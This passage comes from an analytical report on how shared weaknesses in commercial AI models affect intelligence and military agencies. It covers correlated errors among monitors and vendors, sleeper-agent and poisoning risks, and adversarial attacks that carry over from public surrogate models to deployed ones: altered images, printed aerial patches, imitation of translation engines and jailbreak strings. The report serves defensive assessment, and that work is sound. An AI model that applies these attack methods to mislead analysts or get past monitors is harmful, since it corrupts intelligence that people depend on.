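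*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) derives a similar floor for AI monitors in finance. Monitors that share a foundation model share a blind spot, and adding more of them doesn't remove it. Buying from more companies may not help much either. In the simulated markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company.

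However, the floor in the mixture model comes from its all-or-nothing assumption. The correlation between pairs does not determine how often four models fail together. Suppose instead that items range smoothly from those that mislead almost no model to those that mislead nearly every one. If this variation follows a beta distribution, a standard curve for values between 0 and 1, then with the same p = 0.3 and r = 0.5 the chance of misleading all four models is 0.123, and the chance of misleading all of ten models is 0.066. Adding models keeps helping, though slowly. Which description is better depends on whether the models share a few complete blind spots, as in the mixture model, or many partial weaknesses, as in the smoother one.

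The benefit of having several models also depends on how the agency uses them. Assume again that p = 0.05 and r = 0.2, and that the agency has four models, one of them identical to the adversary's surrogate. If the agency sends each item to one model at random, an item that passed the adversary's test has a 43% chance of being misread. If all four models process every item and an analyst reviews each disagreement, the deception succeeds only when all four fail, which has a 20% chance under the mixture model. NSPM-11's preference for several vendors could therefore help much more if analysts compare the outputs. But comparison would quadruple the computing work, and analysts would also have to review the roughly 15% of ordinary items on which the models disagree.

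### The case for separate military models

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that armed forces may have to keep their AI systems separate from commercial foundation models. They say commercial models widen the attack surface through altered inputs, data poisoning and "sleeper agents", hidden behaviours that appear only under certain conditions.

Khlaaf and colleagues' broader complaint is that commercial models lack traceability, the documentation of every component and step in a system's development. Military and safety-critical systems normally require it. An aircraft manufacturer can trace a faulty bolt to its supplier, but an agency that buys a commercial model can't trace every web page and human judgement used to train it. The researchers therefore want governments to assess whether they can build military-only models without commercial sources, and whether such models would be more accurate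 and protect sensitive intelligence better.

Feldman, Dant and Massey made the military version of the argument in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019), before ChatGPT was released. They warned that an adversary could download a public model and search it for inputs that produce wrong responses. They expected the weaknesses to survive when a military adapted the model to its own task, because adaptation changes only a small part of the network. They did not test this, and Bommasani and colleagues' results suggest that whether the weaknesses survive depends on how the model is adapted.

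Feldman and colleagues called reliance on one model "a predictable single point of failure". They proposed that armed forces develop diverse models for the same task and regularly modify or rebuild them, so that an adversary who obtained one could not rely on it in battle. They doubted companies would do this without being asked, because the commercial market rewards performance more than ruggedness.

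Khlaaf and colleagues make the stronger claim that research has shown it is "always possible" to construct attacks that transfer across all existing foundation models, and that an adversary could therefore bypass any fine-tuning or guardrails. They cite one experimental paper from 2023, which found strings of text that made several chatbots comply with requests their developers had trained them to refuse. An experiment on 2023 chatbots can't prove that such an attack exists for every later model, and it provides even less evidence that an adversary can make a model misread a particular document in a particular way.

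Adversarial attacks do not always transfer between machine learning models trained for the same task. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a task on which attacks do not transfer between two simple kinds of classifier, one that separates categories with a straight boundary and one that uses a curved boundary.

In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) studied a more general version of the question, in which an attacker must produce inputs that look like ordinary data but cause many errors in any model that a defender with similar computing power could train. Using techniques from encryption, they constructed a task for which such an attack exists and requires less computing power than the defender has. They also proved that no such attack exists for tasks with bounded "VC dimension", a limit on how complicated the rule to be learned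 can be. Those tasks have a defence that works against every attacker, however powerful.

An agency can take little reassurance from this proof because it concerns classification, in which a model chooses between fixed answers. It doesn't establish whether a defence is possible when a model translates or summarises intercepted messages. Where defence is possible, it may also require much more computation than the attack. Głuch and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that a defender may need about T² computation against an attacker who can use T. If the attacker can use a thousand units, the defender would need about a million.

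A more modest version of Khlaaf and colleagues' claim is reasonable, namely that transfer attacks are sometimes possible and a military buyer has no general guarantee against them. This is a serious objection for anyone who wants the assurance that armed forces expect of a weapon. But nobody can guarantee that a human analyst won't be deceived either, so deciding whether to use a model also requires some idea of how often the attacks work.

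### What a shared model offers in return

One reply is that sharing a model concentrates testing and repair on it. Bommasani and colleagues note that sharing spreads the cost of building a good system and lets an improvement reach every user. Customers complain about a popular commercial model's mistakes and outside researchers look for its faults, while an agency with its own model has to find the faults itself.

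This advantage is smaller for the errors that a foreign service would exploit. Few commercial customers need to know whether a model drops the word "not" from a Russian email about rocket fuel. A service that discovers such a fault will keep quiet about it. The vendor's fixes also reach air-gapped copies late.

Another reply is that an in-house model may be weaker. The general formula above can be used to weigh this against the benefit of independence. Suppose a classified copy of a public model misreads 5% of ordinary items and every deception that fooled the public version in the adversary's tests. The agency's own model misreads 20% of ordinary items, and its failures have a correlation of only 0.1 with the public model's. The formula then gives the agency's own model a 37% chance of misreading one of those deceptions.

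If one item in a hundred is a tested deception, out of 10,000 items the in-house model avoids about 63 of the deceptions but makes 1,485 more ordinary mistakes. It is the better choice only if a successful deception does at least about 24 times as much damage as an ordinary mistake. This is possible, since an adversary chooses deceptions for the damage they will do, while most ordinary mistakes concern unimportant messages. The numbers are invented, but they show that a large loss of accuracy is hard to justify unless deception is common or very damaging. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the shared algorithm is also the better choice if it is accurate enough.

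An agency can sometimes gain independence without losing accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes research on "model multiplicity", which has found that many tasks have many equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. An agency that could train one of these would have a model as good as the commercial one, but its errors would fall on different items. A lack of time and expertise, as at NGA, is a more likely obstacle than lost accuracy.

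Refusing the best available tools also creates risks. If an agency has only enough linguists to read a tenth of the emails it intercepts, it misses every warning in the rest. A model that misreads even a quarter of the emails would still find many of those warnings. Khlaaf and colleagues reply that commercial models may create risks out of proportion to any benefit, but they estimate neither the risks nor the benefit. They also concede that military-only models would still be inaccurate, and that attackers could still extract data by observing the models' outputs.

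An agency could also use an independent model only as a second reader. In the example above, the weaker in-house model would correctly read about 63% of the tested deceptions that misled the commercial copy, and the disagreement would alert an analyst. The two models would also disagree on about a fifth of ordinary items. An agency could not check that many across everything it collects, but it might be able to for the small share of material that an adversary has most reason to falsify.

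## Measurements of how alike commercial models are

How much a foreign intelligence service learns from practising on a public model depends on r, the correlation between that model's failures and those of the deployed model. Researchers have given hundreds of public models the same questions and compared their mistakes. The results give a rough idea of what the Pentagon gains by buying from several vendors.

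### Why raw agreement misleads

Accurate models agree mostly because they are right, so the simplest way to compare two models, counting how often they give the same answer, is misleading. In the invented example below, four models answer ten questions, and the correct answer is always A.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | B | A |
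| X | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | C |
| Y | A | A | A | A | A | B | D | C | B | A |
| Z | A | A | A | A | A | B | D | C | A | D |

W and X agreed on eight questions, and so did Y and Z. But W and X never got the same question wrong, so an adversary who practised on W would learn nothing useful about X. Y got four questions wrong, and Z gave the same wrong answer to three of them, so practising on Y would be good preparation for deceiving Z.

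Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing correction called error consistency. Let c_obs be the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and they fail independently, the expected share is

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Error consistency is the excess over this figure, divided by the largest excess possible:

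k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

W and X are each 90% accurate, so c_exp is 0.82. Their c_obs is 0.80, which gives k = −0.11. Y and Z are each 60% accurate, so c_exp is 0.52, and k is 0.58. When two models are equally accurate, k equals r.

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as a match, so Goel and colleagues devised CAPA ("chance adjusted probabilistic agreement"). It has the same form as k but counts agreement only on the same option, and weights each option by the probability each model gives it. For questions with m options, chance agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1), where a₁ and a₂ are now the average probabilities the models give to the correct option. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracies would.

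Whether two models make the same mistake or different ones matters to an agency that compares their translations. If one translation has the rocket fuel leaving on the 14th and the other on the 11th, an analyst will notice the conflict even if both dates are wrong, but she won't notice an error if both translations omit the same "not".

### What predicts shared mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They applied this measure to answers from two public leaderboards, which rank models on multiple-choice questions about academic and professional subjects.

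One study compared 349 models on 12,032 questions, using the leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard that includes proprietary models, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, and pairs that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% at random.

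Having the same developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face but only 2.2 points on Helm. Sharing a base architecture, which Kim and colleagues could check only for the open models, raised it by 7.6 points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed more often than two average models did, by about 13.5 points on Helm and 5 points on Hugging Face.

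Models from different companies can also give nearly all the same wrong answers. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. An agency that bought both for variety would have gained almost none. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two.

Goel and colleagues found the same pattern with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions, so they did not think difficulty explained the trend. Their preliminary analysis also suggested that changing architecture might not be enough to make models more diverse.

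This may be a problem for the Pentagon, whose 30-day rule favours each vendor's newest model. Choosing the strongest model from every company may reduce the variety gained by using several companies, although stronger models also make fewer mistakes overall.

### Hard questions and shared weaknesses

Two models may fail on the same question simply because it is hard. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their measure did not allow for this. One of them, Nikhil Garg, later helped to test how much it mattered. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards using a method from educational testing. It estimates the chance that model j gets item i right as

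P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ reflects how easy the item is, and aᵢ reflects how well the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the total into a probability. Jo and colleagues compared these predicted probabilities with the models' actual results and measured the correlation that remained.

Allowing for difficulty shrank the excess correlation substantially and made it slightly negative for some pairs. In the Hugging Face data, some similarity remained, and the models clustered roughly by developer and family. Jo and colleagues concluded that there was some monoculture among those models but could not determine whether the same was true for Helm.

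The method can also hide a monoculture. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, their errors seemed unrelated. As they added models from other companies, the OpenAI models' errors began to show a correlation. If every model in a sample has the same blind spot, the method will attribute the resulting errors to the difficulty of the questions.

Why two models fail together matters little to a forger. A forger who tests letters on a public model will find sentences that confuse every model as well as sentences that exploit a shared quirk, and r counts both kinds. But a forger may not need a model to find the hard sentences, since a good linguist could pick out many of them. The cause matters more to a buyer. If the models share mistakes because they learned from similar data, an agency might avoid those mistakes by using a model trained differently. If the sentences are simply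 hard, another vendor's model will probably fail on them too, and so might a separate military model.

### Summaries and forecasts

Analysts mostly use language models to produce text, which is harder to score than multiple-choice answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. Each model wrote 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as an advertisement for phone cases. Software then turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two embeddings u and v is

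cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The average similarity between responses from different models was between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o scored 0.81 and sometimes used the same phrases word for word.

Responses paired at random had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this was a weak baseline. Two advertisements for phone cases will resemble each other more than either resembles a poem. They found that much of the similarity came from answering the same request. Some similarity remained after accounting for this, but they did not resolve whether the "hivemind" is real. Two accurate summaries of an intercepted email should also be similar, so this measure provides little evidence about shared misreadings.

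Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether models that write alike also fail alike. They compared 38 models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Grok, on ten sets of test questions. For each of the 703 pairs they calculated

shared-error rate = (cases where both give the same wrong answer) / (cases where at least one is wrong)

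and corrected it for chance. Similarity of meaning predicted almost nothing. The corrected rate was 0.139 for the pairs whose responses differed most in meaning and 0.141 for the pairs whose responses differed least.

A measure based on file compression worked better. Software can compress two texts into a smaller file when they share patterns. Tieman and Markou adjusted this measure for how often each character appeared. Among the pairs that shared the fewest patterns, the rate of shared errors, corrected for chance, was 0.086, about half the 0.167 for the pairs that shared the most. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would predict, though part of the excess may come from some questions being harder than others, which the correction does not fully account for.

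Forecasting is closer to an intelligence analyst's work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about whether an event would happen. These high correlations are weak evidence of shared reasoning. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. The measure also inflates the correlations, because each error is the forecast probability minus the same outcome, recorded as 0 or 1. If two forecasters guessed independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half the questions turned out "yes", their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.86.

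### What a second or third vendor adds

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), by an Apple researcher, is the most useful study for judging a purchase from several vendors. Kohli gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each pair was the one that most of 100 human readers had chosen. This is a simple test of reading comprehension, so it is closer than an exam question to interpreting an intercepted email.

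The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converted this into a number of effective votes, meaning the number of fully independent models that would provide as much information. If k models have an average correlation of r, that number is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0, n equals k, and if r is 1, n is 1 no matter how many models the buyer adds. Kohli's nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models at the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. On two similar sets of sentences, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.4 and 2.5 independent ones.

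The table applies the formula to two and three models at several of the correlations Kohli measured. The last column gives the chance that a deception that worked on one model will also work on the other. It uses the earlier formula for P(D | S) and assumes that each model misreads 5% of items.

| Correlation (r) | Where Kohli found it | Two models are worth | Three models are worth | Chance that a tested deception works |
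|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | Least similar pair | 1.7 | 2.3 | 20% |
| 0.39 | Average pair | 1.4 | 1.7 | 42% |
| 0.44 | Pairs from the same company | 1.4 | 1.6 | 46% |
| 0.60 | Claude and Gemini | 1.2 | 1.4 | 62% |

A reasonable guess from these figures is that a second vendor adds about 0.4 of an independent model and a third adds about 0.25. That is much less than one independent model per contract, but still worth having. A deception that worked in testing would nearly always work against a model with the same weights and instructions, but on these assumptions it would work less than half the time against another vendor's model.

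Most of that benefit comes from using a different model, and choosing one from a different company adds little more. Pairs from the same company had an average correlation of 0.44, only slightly above the 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. But this comparison is weak because Kohli had only two same-company pairs, from OpenAI and Meta. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each company, the seven models were equivalent to just 1.9 independent ones.

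*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), a civilian study of software security, also gives a low figure, estimating that five models were worth about 1.6 independent ones. But the calculation appears to include the models' correct answers as well as their mistakes. By that method, five perfect models would count as one, so the result doesn't show how often the models made the same mistake.

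A majority vote among several models can reject correct answers that some of them gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

Kohli's main test gives an idea of how sending disagreements to an analyst would work instead. The majority of the nine models gave the wrong answer on 280 of the 1,000 items. The models disagreed on about 251 of those, so an analyst who examined every disagreement would have had a chance to correct them, but would have had to examine 681 items in all. Kohli deliberately included many ambiguous sentences, so ordinary emails should produce fewer disagreements.

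Agencies that use different models to choose what to read would still miss some of the same documents. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had picked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, just as many intercepted emails aren't worth reading, so the 20% overstates the harm.

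### Limits of the comparison with the Pentagon

The Pentagon's figure could be higher or lower than Kohli's average. By September 2026, Maven users had ChatGPT and Grok, but Kohli did not test Grok, and the OpenAI models in the panel were GPT-4o and its smaller version. Tieman and Markou included newer models from both vendors. By their compression measure, one GPT-5.6 and Grok pair was slightly further apart than the characters in their responses predicted. This is mildly encouraging for the Pentagon, but it concerns how the two models write and doesn't show how often both misread the same document.

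Public tests also differ from intelligence work. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, but there are many ways to mistranslate a sentence, so two models may be less likely to make the same mistake when translating. Test questions are often available online, and models that learned the same published answers may agree more than they would on a new intercept. Instructions, documents and extra training can also make government versions less alike than the public models, or more alike if several agencies use the same ones.

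The tests also measure errors that occur by chance, so they are only a rough guide to the errors a deceiver looks for. Two models that rarely fail together on ordinary emails might still share the one weakness a forger finds. An r of 0.6, on the other hand, might come mainly from shared mistakes on sentences so ambiguous that an analyst would check the original anyway. Estimating r for deliberate deception therefore requires trying the same attack on both models.

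## Experiments on carrying attacks from accessible models to inaccessible ones

Many researchers have prepared a deceptive input on one model and then tried it on another whose workings they could not see. Most used ordinary photographs, and a few used aerial images or sentences for translation. Success rates vary widely. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven methods on the same ten commercial models. The best method misled the models 77.1% of the time on average, and the worst 0.6%.

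A success rate also depends on the attacker's aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. An untargeted attack may be enough for someone hiding a missile launcher, but making an analyst see eight launchers in an empty field requires a targeted attack, which is harder.

### Why attacks transfer and why they fail

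An attack on a digital image usually adds a small change to it. If x is the original, the altered image is

x′ = x + δ, where every value in δ lies between −ε and ε

Images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so with ε = 16/255 each value can change by at most 16. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a second image, t, and looks for a δ that makes the surrogate's encoder represent x + δ and t almost identically. The attack transfers if the target model's encoder, which the attacker never uses, also gives x + δ and t similar representations.

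Sometimes the surrogate and the target contain the same encoder. *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (2017) reports that targeted attacks transferred well between models that answer questions about pictures, and attributes this to their shared encoder, ResNet-152.

Models with different encoders can also share weaknesses if the encoders were trained in similar ways. In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) prepared attacks on CLIP, whose encoder was trained to match pictures with captions. Attacks they prepared on an encoder of the same design, but trained to sort pictures into categories, transferred much less well, so the difference came from the training.

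Nie and colleagues looked for the shared features directly. They gave 1,000 pictures with captions to several models and compared the models' internal features with a measure called centred kernel alignment. Let X and Y hold two models' features for the same pictures, with one picture in each row and each column's average subtracted. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The result is 1 if the two models arrange the pictures in the same pattern, even if one pattern is a rotated or enlarged copy of the other. The similarity between the CLIP encoders and two open chatbots that accept images did not peak at the final layers, where most earlier attacks had worked. When Nie and colleagues extended their attack to several late layers of the image encoders, average success on six commercial models rose from 60.7% to 71.2%.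 This is better evidence than the similarity scores alone, because it shows that exploiting the shared features makes attacks transfer more often.

An attacker can also fit the surrogate too closely. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, compared several ways of matching an altered picture to a target picture. The method that produced the closest match on the surrogates had the lowest success rate on commercial models, presumably because it exploited peculiarities of the surrogates that the commercial models lacked. Using one encoder instead of three also cut their own method's success rate by about 40%.

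Attacks also fail because encoders respond to different parts of a picture. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) compared ten encoders on the same image and found that they concentrated on quite different areas. An attacker who puts most of the change where it affects the surrogate may therefore alter an area that has little effect on the target's answer.

A failed attack can still make a model's description vague. Li and colleagues examined failures of three earlier methods and found words such as "blurry" or "abstract" in 6% to 21% of GPT-4o's answers and 45% to 76% of Gemini 2.0's. An analyst might take such words as a warning, although haze over an airfield could also produce them.

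### Identical weights, with other instructions or a real camera

Copies of a model with identical weights should make the same mistakes on the same inputs, but it is uncertain whether an attack still works when the instructions change or the attacker can't edit the image file.

Nie and colleagues tested an attack on six commercial models from several companies without tailoring it to the questions the models would be asked. They altered 300 photographs so that models would identify different scenes in them, then asked ordinary questions about the originals. Average accuracy was 60.7% on the unaltered photographs and 16.1% on the altered ones. An adversary who doesn't know an agency's system prompt faces a similar problem, though a system prompt may be far longer and more specific than a question about a photograph.

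Telling a model to reason for longer does not reliably help it resist these attacks. In the same study, GPT-5.5 described the attacker's scene for 64% of the altered pictures without reasoning and for 70% with high reasoning effort. Li and colleagues had already found that reasoning models such as o1 resisted their attack no better than similar models that answered at once. They suggested this was because the reasoning takes place in text, while the part of the model that interprets the picture stays much the same.

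Fooling a model that analyzes satellite images is harder because the deceiver has to put the pattern on the ground, and it must still work after being printed, exposed to sunlight and weather, and photographed. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) describes one of the first demonstrations, in which Du and colleagues printed patterns, photographed them from the air in a real scene and ran a car detector on the photographs. They also examined the effects of lighting, weather and season, and concluded that the threat was realistic. But they attacked only one detector, so the result is evidence that a printed pattern can still work when photographed, not that it will transfer to an unknown model.

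*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) developed printed patterns to hide aircraft from aerial detectors, and noted that other researchers had tried their patterns only on digital files. In *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (2023), Lian, Wang and colleagues placed patterns around objects rather than on them, and reported that the patterns transferred well between aerial detectors. Leaving the objects uncovered would suit a military unit that has to keep its launchers ready for use.

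There is still little evidence on physical attacks. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) examines the difference between a pattern's effect in a digital file and its effect after printing and aerial photography, and describes the effectiveness and transferability of such attacks as "relatively underexplored". Its target was a detector trained on ordinary photographs and then fine-tuned on overhead pictures of cars. Distance also makes these attacks harder, because a pattern that is clear from a low-flying aircraft may cover only a few pixels in a satellite image.

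### Models built on a public encoder

In 2019 Feldman and colleagues predicted that a public model's weaknesses would persist when a military adapted it to a new task. Hu and colleagues tested this kind of transfer on civilian models. They used two public CLIP encoders, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-L, as surrogates and attacked more than 20 models that other researchers had built on CLIP for four tasks. The untargeted attack (ε = 8/255) distorted the surrogate's representation of every part of a picture and used no information about the target models' tasks.

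In the first task, the model had to label every pixel in a picture. Researchers score this from 0 to 100 by the average overlap between the areas the model marks and the correct areas. The table shows four of the targets.

| Target model | Its encoder | Score on normal pictures | After an attack made on ViT-B/16 | After an attack made on ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | ViT-B | 54.1 | 6.1 | 30.8 |
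| ZegFormer | ViT-B | 41.3 | 9.1 | 7.6 |
| CAT-Seg | ViT-L | 62.0 | 21.6 | 30.8 |
| FC-CLIP | ConvNeXt-L | 57.0 | 24.8 | 0.9 |

The attack usually did the most damage when the surrogate's design matched the target's encoder, as with FC-CLIP, though ZegFormer was an exception. Even a mismatched surrogate lowered the score of every model in the table by more than 40%, so an adversary might not need to know which public encoder an agency had chosen. Hu and colleagues also ran two older attack methods on the same surrogates. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, these reduced SAN's score only to 49.1 and 34.3. A change of the permitted size therefore causes the collapse only if the attack method is good.

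Hu and colleagues attacked object detectors that can look for whatever a user types, as the OWL-ViT detector in Vantor's software does. Their best attack cut the detectors' scores to 29% of normal on categories that the developers had used in training, and to 14% on new categories. Hu and colleagues suggest that the detectors relied more on CLIP's original knowledge for the new categories. If so, an agency would gain some protection by training a detector on its own secretly labelled launchers, but a detector that keeps 29% of its score would still miss most launchers under this attack.

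The attack was much weaker against models that answer questions about pictures, possibly because these models often rely on clues in the wording of the question. They kept 67% of their normal accuracy on average. For LLaVA, an open chatbot that accepts images, accuracy fell from 54.1% to 37.6% with one surrogate and only to 50.2% with the other.

Models built for different tasks often made the same mistake. In one example, most wrongly found a person in the scene. If an agency's detector and its language model both used encoders related to CLIP, a planted pattern could make the detector draw a box around a nonexistent launcher and the language model describe one too. An analyst might take the agreement as confirmation from two independent tools.

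These results are grouped by encoder design, not by how much of the encoder each developer had retrained, so they can't show how much fine-tuning would stop an attack. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) addresses that question more directly. In its scenario, the attacker has a public image model and targets a version of it fine-tuned on a different dataset, either in full or by training only a small number of weights. The paper also argues that a change designed for one image is stronger than a universal one meant to work on any image. A forger editing a single photograph can use the stronger kind, but a pattern painted on a roof has to work in every satellite photograph of it, so it is closer to a universal change.

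Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, applied the idea to satellite and aerial images, using public general-purpose vision models as surrogates for models that developers had adapted to such images. Their method disturbed selected units inside the public model and needed no information about the specialised subject. An adversary could therefore begin developing an attack on an overhead-imagery model without NGA's pictures or labels. But Bai and colleagues attacked classifiers, which assign a category to an image, and this is easier than detecting a launcher somewhere in a large scene.

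These studies suggest that fine-tuning is not a reliable defence for image models. They are weaker evidence about tuned language models such as Claude Gov, because none tested whether a misleading document still works after fine-tuning.

### New versions of a model

An attack developed on one version of a model can be much less effective against another. Hu and colleagues prepared an attack with full access to the smaller of two versions of SAN. The attack cut that version's score from 54.1 to 7.1, but the larger version's score fell only from 57.7 to 36.5.

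Commercial versions released close together can behave much more alike. Li and colleagues altered 100 photographs using three public CLIP encoders as surrogates, with ε = 16/255, and didn't query the commercial models while preparing them. Each commercial model then described the altered picture and the target picture. A language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.3 counted as a success. The attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o, 95% on GPT-4.5 and 94% on o1. If GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 received the same 100 altered pictures, at least 90 worked on both, since no more than five failed on each.

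Chance similarity between descriptions is unlikely to explain the results of this test, because an older attack, AttackVLM, succeeded on only 2% of the pictures with GPT-4o under the same scoring rule.

Nie and colleagues tried Li and colleagues' method on newer models, with the same three encoders. They used 1,000 photographs and counted a success only if the similarity was above 0.5. The table compares the two tests and adds results for Nie and colleagues' new method.

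| Vendor | Li and colleagues' method in 2025 (similarity above 0.3) | The same method in 2026 (similarity above 0.5) | Nie and colleagues' method in 2026 (similarity above 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 95% | GPT-5.4: 29.1% | GPT-5.4: 77.2% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0: 78% | Gemini 3.1: 38.2% | Gemini 3.1: 80.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5: 29% | Claude 4.6: 42.8% | Claude 4.6: 81.6% |
| xAI | Not tested | Grok 4.3: 37.6% | Grok 4.3: 85.7% |

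The fall from 95% to 29% on OpenAI's models exaggerates the improvement. The older method's average similarity score on GPT-5.4 was 0.325, so some pictures that failed the stricter rule would probably have passed the looser one. On Anthropic's models, success rose despite the stricter rule, so newer versions aren't always harder to fool. Nie and colleagues cite the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the Claude and Gemini models they tested were probably not their vendors' strongest.

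Nie and colleagues generated new pictures with the old method, so they didn't test whether a picture saved in 2025 would still work, which matters to an adversary who plants an altered photograph and waits months for an agency to collect it. Fast updates under the 30-day rule might defeat that adversary, but they would protect less against one who keeps making new pictures, because about 18 months after Li and colleagues published, researchers had a much stronger method that needed no new surrogates.

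### Copies of a translation engine

An adversary can also train a surrogate on the target's outputs, a form of distillation. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, did this with the public translation services of Google, Bing and Systran. They sent each service about 4.5 million English sentences and trained a model on the German translations it returned. They estimated that the data for a model could cost as little as $10. On a standard set of news sentences, the copies came within 0.6 points of the originals on BLEU, a 100-point score for how closely a translation's words and phrases match a reference.

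Wallace and colleagues then selected 200 sentences and tried to reverse the meaning of one word in each translation. They altered the English until the imitation produced the German antonym, without inserting that antonym or its synonyms. The attack worked on the imitations for 77% to 87.5% of the sentences and changed about 10% to 13% of the tokens. Of the altered sentences that worked on an imitation, 22% also worked on Google, 12% on Bing and 23% on Systran. These last three percentages directly measure P(D | S), the chance that an attack that works on the surrogate also works on the target.

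Wallace and colleagues also tested whether imitating Google's system helped attacks carry over to it. Attacks prepared on an ordinary translation model, which had not learned from Google's outputs, worked on Google's system 8.8% of the time. The researchers described this as about half the rate for the imitation model, but did not specify which type of attack they were comparing.

The researchers made a cleaner comparison in a simulation with their own models. They searched for gibberish that a model would translate as a hostile sentence. When the surrogate was an imitation of the target model, 38% of the attacks worked on the target, compared with only 11.5% when the two models had learned from separate halves of the same dataset. A similar surrogate therefore made a large difference, unlike in the photograph experiments, where three free encoders were enough to mislead many companies' models.

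Some errors that Wallace and colleagues found would be serious in intelligence work. By changing one number in a sentence, they got Google to translate 102°F as 22°C. They also found a phrase that made Bing omit the phrase and everything after it in 76 of 100 test sentences. A similar phrase in the middle of an intercepted email could hide the end of the message from an analyst who saw only the translation.

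A third test targeted Systran, whose owner says US defence and intelligence agencies have long used it. Wallace and colleagues added a phrase to ordinary sentences and compared Systran's translations with and without it. The BLEU score between the two sets was 5.5, so they had almost nothing in common. Adding seven random tokens instead left the score at about 60, so adding nonsense alone does not explain the damage.

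Many of these inputs would look strange to anyone who opened the original text, but linguists don't read every original. A more serious limit is that the attacks worked on public services in April 2020 and only from English into German, whereas US agencies mostly need translations into English. The targets were also dedicated translation engines, so the figures don't reliably show how vulnerable a language model would be when asked to translate. Wallace and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the three companies.

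An air gap would prevent an adversary from copying a classified engine this way, but not from copying the vendor's public product. A vendor can make copying harder by returning slightly altered translations that disrupt the copy's training. In the simulation, the strongest setting of this defence reduced successful transfers from 38% to 27%, but it also lowered translation quality somewhat.

### Models that share only components and data

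Nie and colleagues' new method worked on models developed separately by different companies. Its success rate across the ten main targets ranged from 62.3% on MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on Grok 4.3. Preparing each picture took about four minutes on one consumer graphics card and required no queries to the targets. An adversary would not need to know which vendor an agency used.

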